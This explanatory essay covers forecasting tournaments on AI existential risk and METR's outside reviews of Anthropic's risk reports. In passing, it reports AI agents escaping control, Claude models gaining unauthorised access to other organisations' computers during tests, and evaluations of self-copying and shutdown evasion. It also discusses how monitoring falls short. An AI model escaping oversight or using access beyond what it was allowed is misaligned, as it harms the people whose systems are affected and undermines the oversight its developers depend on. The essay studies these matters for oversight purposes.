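In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the five competing research teams, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the chances of events such as a country leaving the euro by a certain date. The volunteers could revise their estimates as news came in.

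The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting until June. If it lasts, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it collapses, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (The tournament used a version that doubles these figures.)

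The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30. CIA officials had told Pipes to make as strong a case as he could, and he faced no such penalty for exaggerating.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so it could measure what improved their forecasts. About an hour of training improved scores by roughly 10%. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner later wrote that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project also grouped its best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams.

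Finally, the project used a computer to combine the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the average closer to 0% or 100%. This can help when people have different information. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each has a different piece of evidence that justifies an estimate of 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so together they justify odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93%, although the average estimate is 70%. Pushing the average higher can therefore recover some of what a group with a hidden profile fails to share. But if all three had read the same report, 70% would be right, and pushing it higher would be a mistake.

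The project's combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. The evidence for the project's methods is much better than the evidence for structured analytic techniques, because the project randomly assigned forecasters to different methods and scored their forecasts against real events.

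However, most of the evidence concerns geopolitical events no more than two years ahead, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The paper cites one study in which experts made forecasts 25 years ahead. On some kinds of question, these forecasts beat a simple extrapolation from past rates, but they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

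From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these two figures the other way round, but the results themselves count 88 superforecasters.)

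The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's summary of its arguments. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. The table gives the median estimates for AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
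| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap between their forecasts. When participants assumed, in a survey after the tournament, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

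Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. That might mean better forecasters worry less, but both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters did better overall because they were good at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. The superforecasters, though outsiders to the experts' fields, were therefore a small expert community too, and the score partly rewarded knowing their opinions.

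### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look for questions that could settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in a 2024 report, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put extinction risk below 1% in the tournament. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

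The sceptics read material on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

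At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

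The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds by 2030, and tested the most promising. A good question has an uncertain answer that would change people's estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. On the project's scale, where 100% would mean finding out whether the catastrophe happens, the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty. The best questions the concerned group found scored about the same.

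The table shows some of the most informative questions. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first, then the sceptics'.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk from AI by 2100 if it does |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
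| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the named alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned participants would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change. Nguyen's echo chambers also depend on whom people trust, but Rosenberg and colleagues think a milder explanation is more likely, in which each group assumes that people who reason as it does would change their minds only for a good reason. Under either explanation, neither group could settle the question by citing its own experts.

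The researchers expected the answer to the question about evaluators to narrow the disagreement most, shrinking the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### Why the two camps stayed apart

The researchers doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. That is one of the better tests of whether a group has listened to its critics. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

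That argument matters because the estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome people treat as normal. Sceptics tended to list the steps that would have to happen for everyone to die. If there are five steps, each with a 40% chance, the risk is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Concerned participants tended to list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five of those, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the risk is 41%. These numbers are invented, but none of them looks unreasonable by itself. One participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". They are frames in the same sense as the nuclear planners' focus on blast.

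The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see AI behave dangerously in practice. If that is right, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have affected the sceptics more than another month of discussion would have, and the same eleven people would be worth asking again.

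On some questions, the two groups' forecasts were closer than their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

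Arithmetic also partly explains why the estimates moved so little. A consistent forecaster cannot expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Persuasion was even less likely because the organisers chose people with strongly opposed views, and the sceptics had already kept their estimates below 1% through months of argument in 2022.

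Adversarial collaborations between scientists have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The study included only people who had finished a project, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. Scientists can also usually run an experiment together, while the participants in 2023 had only each other's arguments and no new data.

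### How the short-range questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
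|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these forecasts give Brier scores, where lower is better, of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

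The experts were clearly closer, giving the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four questions mostly tested whether AI would improve faster than people expected, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

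Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as it had in the Good Judgment Project. However, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters have not always been too cautious about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results on five tests. Two forecasts were nearly exact. The forecasters expected too little progress on cybersecurity and computer use, but too much on fixing software bugs, where they predicted 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. They were forecasting about a year ahead, while the 2022 participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

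### The 2026 update

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

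The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical about AI in 2022, now gave the slightly earlier date. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, superforecasters who had also answered nine months before raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. The question was not about extinction, and the superforecasters may not have been the same people, but the result suggests that watching AI improve changed people's minds more than discussion had. Amodei and the AI companies' employees changed their minds in much the same way.

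Even the new forecasts soon looked low. The panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

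In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts also predicted much slower change than the heads of AI companies did when they warned of imminent superintelligence. But the medians don't show how much doubt there was. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

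Some of the people most worried about AI have revised their timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then moved theirs earlier in 2026. This is some evidence that they respond to new information, though it doesn't show that their forecasts are right.

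### When outsiders add error

Adding an outsider with unrelated errors improves a group's average only if the outsider is about as skilled as its members. In 2022 the superforecasters erred in the same direction as the experts, and by more. On the Olympiad question, the average of the two groups' forecasts would have been about 5.5%, with a worse Brier score than the experts' 8.6%. A funder or government that had listened to the superforecasters to correct for the AI safety community's enthusiasm would have been less prepared for what followed.

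Outsiders did better than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change may explain both why they did better on hydrogen and why they did worse on AI. This habit is sensible for someone who knows little about a technology, but nobody could have known in 2022 whether AI or hydrogen would be the exception.

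The superforecasters could still be right about extinction. They expected AI to become very powerful eventually, and disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But given the sceptics' answers about AGI by 2070, faster progress should have raised their risk estimates somewhat.

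### Who took part, and what nobody can score

Both camps have complained about the selection of participants. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers. A reader of the 2023 results argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. That is plausible, but a superforecaster's reputation also depends on not being swayed by dramatic stories.

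One result would be very weak evidence of which long-range estimate was more reasonable. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2100, an estimate of 0.1% will score almost perfectly, but one of 25% will also score well, at 0.06. If AI does cause a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to score the estimates. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but the institute doesn't know how much a good record by then should count towards a forecast for 2100.

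Organisers have tried to get round this by asking people what other people will think, as the 2023 project did with superforecasters and alignment researchers. Such questions can be confusing, but publishing a number at least gave outsiders something definite to check. After readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented one of these questions, the institute corrected both its panel report and *Introducing LEAP*.

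People also seem to be poor at predicting what would change their own minds, which is a serious weakness in a method that relies on those predictions. Participants in the 2023 project considered a scenario in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the concerned group had ten minutes to answer, their median estimate of the risk by 2100 in that scenario was 37%. When they had about an hour, it was 17%, below their original estimate. Concerned participants had also often expected new policies to make little difference to their views, but three of them gave policy attention as their reason for changing.

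### From a better probability to a better strategy

Even an accurate estimate of the risk might not settle what to do about it. In 2022 the experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave the largest share to AI. One participant in 2023 thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Some policies would be justified at 25% and not at 1%, but this view suggests that the two camps could have agreed on many precautions without first agreeing on a number.

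The forecasts are less useful for judging whether a particular policy works. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 5% chance to an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030, and put the risk at 9% if it happened. Countries able to agree on a pause would probably also be better at handling AI in other ways, and most participants seem to have taken that into account, so the drop in risk from 25% to 9% doesn't measure the effect of the pause itself. A government choosing whether to seek a pause needs to know that effect.

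Forecasters could help more with narrower decisions whose results will be known soon. They might estimate how long hospitals with and without offline backups would take to recover from a cyberattack, and researchers could compare those estimates with recovery times from real attacks within a year or two. That would give a funder some evidence on whether to pay for resilience. Someone would still have to think of backups first, and Brier scores, which measure only forecasting accuracy, would not reflect that contribution.

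## Outside review of AI companies' risk reports

An AI company has to decide whether its newest model is safe enough to use before it can know whether it is right, but it can write down its reasoning and let outsiders check it. Anthropic began doing this in 2025, and its main reviewer has been METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI. METR's staff know the subject and publish their disagreements, but they belong to much the same small field as the people whose work they check.

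### How Anthropic makes its case

A risk report is a company's own argument about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another, 186 pages long, on 14 August. It rates several dangers separately, including misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts against people's intentions and could do great harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk in August from "very low" to "low".

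The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do but is unknown to the company. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment, but are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the severe kind. It also claims to have considered the right threats, which is especially hard for insiders to check.

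*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers. Anthropic also showed the full text to METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether its redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). The August 2026 report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although the assessment is of Claude models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of that report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

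### Agreement for different reasons

Three METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

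The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. If the methods would have missed it, the rating is weak evidence, as Team B's pessimistic verdict was, because Anthropic might have reached the same rating whether the risk was low or high.

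The difference in reasons will matter more as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, misaligned and not stopped by safeguards. In an invented example, a company might put those three chances at 10%, 5% and 20%, and a reviewer might put them at 0.5%, 40% and 50%. Both would estimate the overall risk at 0.1%. If both give the next model a 50% chance of being capable enough and leave the other chances unchanged, the company's estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 10%, which is twenty times as high.

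Readers can't check all of the reviewers' reasons, because Anthropic left some examples out of the public report. Those examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers learn that the public report is too favourable but not by how much.

### How fast research was speeding up

METR had already criticised Anthropic's judgments about automated research, in which AI helps to develop its successors. In its February risk report, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophe from such research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

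In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but left out how close it was to two. The CIA's public paper on Iraq had hidden doubt in a similar way.

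METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

The same day, METR published a separate study of the speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

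The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times the old rate, but other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

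METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, the pace without the extra help would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, and by somewhat more counting the help it gave before October 2025. On these rough numbers, Anthropic's August estimate was fairly close. METR's objection that the company understated the speed-up is strongest as a criticism of how it presented its uncertainty to the public.

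### What the reviews changed

On 10 November, five days after METR's two publications, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

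Anthropic moved towards METR's position within a week, but METR's review may not have been the reason. Anthropic had three more months of its own data than in August, including everything it had shown METR, and a company can face legal trouble for playing down a known risk to investors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The review may have changed his mind, or he may have held those views already. METR had relied largely on observed progress, while Anthropic gave a different basis for its decision.

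It is also unclear whether the reviews affected Anthropic's plans. Later in November, Anthropic delayed its next large training run to improve security and alignment. METR's doubts about the misalignment section could have contributed to that decision, but so could the incidents and resignations of the summer and autumn. The higher misalignment rating came before the October review, so that review cannot have caused it.

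The smaller effects of outside review are easier to trace. In 2025 Anthropic edited its pilot report in response to internal and external reviews. After criticising the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in ways it had already seen, though the criticism may not have been the only reason.

The clearest effect came from preparing for a review, and required no criticism from the reviewer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found some that their earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, and found no others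 as serious.

Reviewers can't easily find problems a company doesn't know about by reading its written argument. For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons were not running on some contractors' conversations with the models. Until the company disclosed the gap itself, a reviewer could have checked its reasoning line by line without finding it.

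Most of these exchanges lack a formal answer. McCandlish replied on social media, which is better than silence, but Anthropic could have gone through METR's main objections and said which it accepted and why. The rules American intelligence analysts must follow when they set aside an alternative would be a reasonable model.

### Access and redaction

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff access much like an employee's, with company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company gave up any veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

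That power mattered greatly in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

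The reason Anthropic gave is plausible, because a description of what speeds up research could help a competitor. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which details would help a competitor and which would only embarrass the company. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it. A second team might have interpreted it differently, but would have needed access to it.

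Other companies have also accepted outside review, though not always of a report they wrote. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* notes that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR shared. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

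| Review in 2026 | What METR could use | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Each company approved the non-public evidence that METR shared |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
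| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Test scores of unreleased models, internal data and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The Anthropic review with much deeper access was also harder for the public to check than the other. Deeper access probably improves the reviewers' judgment, but readers have to take more of it on trust. The joint pilot has another advantage, since reviewers who see four companies can tell whether one is unusual. METR (2026) has since argued for reviewing each company periodically as a whole, instead of one model at a time. This would suit models that a company uses internally for months and never releases.

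### Reviewers from the same small field

The harshest criticism of the arrangement is Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written just after Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges replies that METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no legal authority, and Anthropic can send it away. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

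Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared office that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges argues that many METR staff could not meet that standard.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also has indirect financial ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in the company. Coefficient Giving paid for the research centre from which METR split off, and it funded a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the foundation always meant that money for METR, but admits having no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran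 the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He co-wrote the 2025 pilot report that METR reviewed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the company's requirements, saying that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part. The operational part is harder to meet, since an organisation that studies secret models needs companies to keep giving it access.

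METR's defenders can point to its published record. It found the reasoning in both the February and August reports inadequate, and showed that the company's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording. A reviewer protecting friends would be unlikely to publish such findings. METR also discloses its ties and says when redactions affect its conclusions, and much of Gyges's evidence comes from these disclosures.

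Expertise is scarce as well. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An unconnected reviewer without that knowledge may add little, and the trade-off can be roughly estimated with the arithmetic for panels of judges. If a connected reviewer is as skilled as the company and their errors correlate at 0.5, the two together count as 1.33 independent judges. An unconnected reviewer with twice the company's expected squared error would raise the total to 1.5, if the two estimates were weighted properly. The unconnected reviewer is the worse choice only when that error is more than three times the company's. A good physicist or safety engineer might stay below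 that limit after some months of study, but an accountant probably wouldn't.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. Adding reviewers will help most if some come from outside the usual expert community and see the same evidence as METR.

The shared background may more subtly affect which questions reviewers ask. METR has challenged Anthropic's evidence, reasoning and wording, but only about how dangerous particular models or research methods are. The August report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating at the frontier of AI. The company's whole strategy depends on those benefits being real, but METR's reviews of the report in October and November dealt with other sections. A reviewer who thought no company should be building such models might have started with the section on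 benefits.

### Proposals to make review compulsory

So far the companies have agreed to outside review voluntarily. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The law Amodei proposed in November would make outside review compulsory and let the government block risky training.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it stronger than the proposed Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He says it was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the draft seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but defended the company's wider record.

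Some people inside the field think it is too early for compulsory audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while at METR, points out that an auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about losing control of their models, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence first, so that standards don't rest on the private judgment of a few experts. METR's redacted November study illustrates her concern well.

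A law could still fix some problems before those methods exist. It could stop a company from choosing its own reviewer or ending access after a bad report. It could also give a government office the full text of every redacted review and let it ask a second team whether the evidence supports the first team's conclusions. Competitors would learn nothing from that, and the public would no longer depend on one team's judgment. The office would need its own experts, but many qualified people have worked with the people they would be checking.
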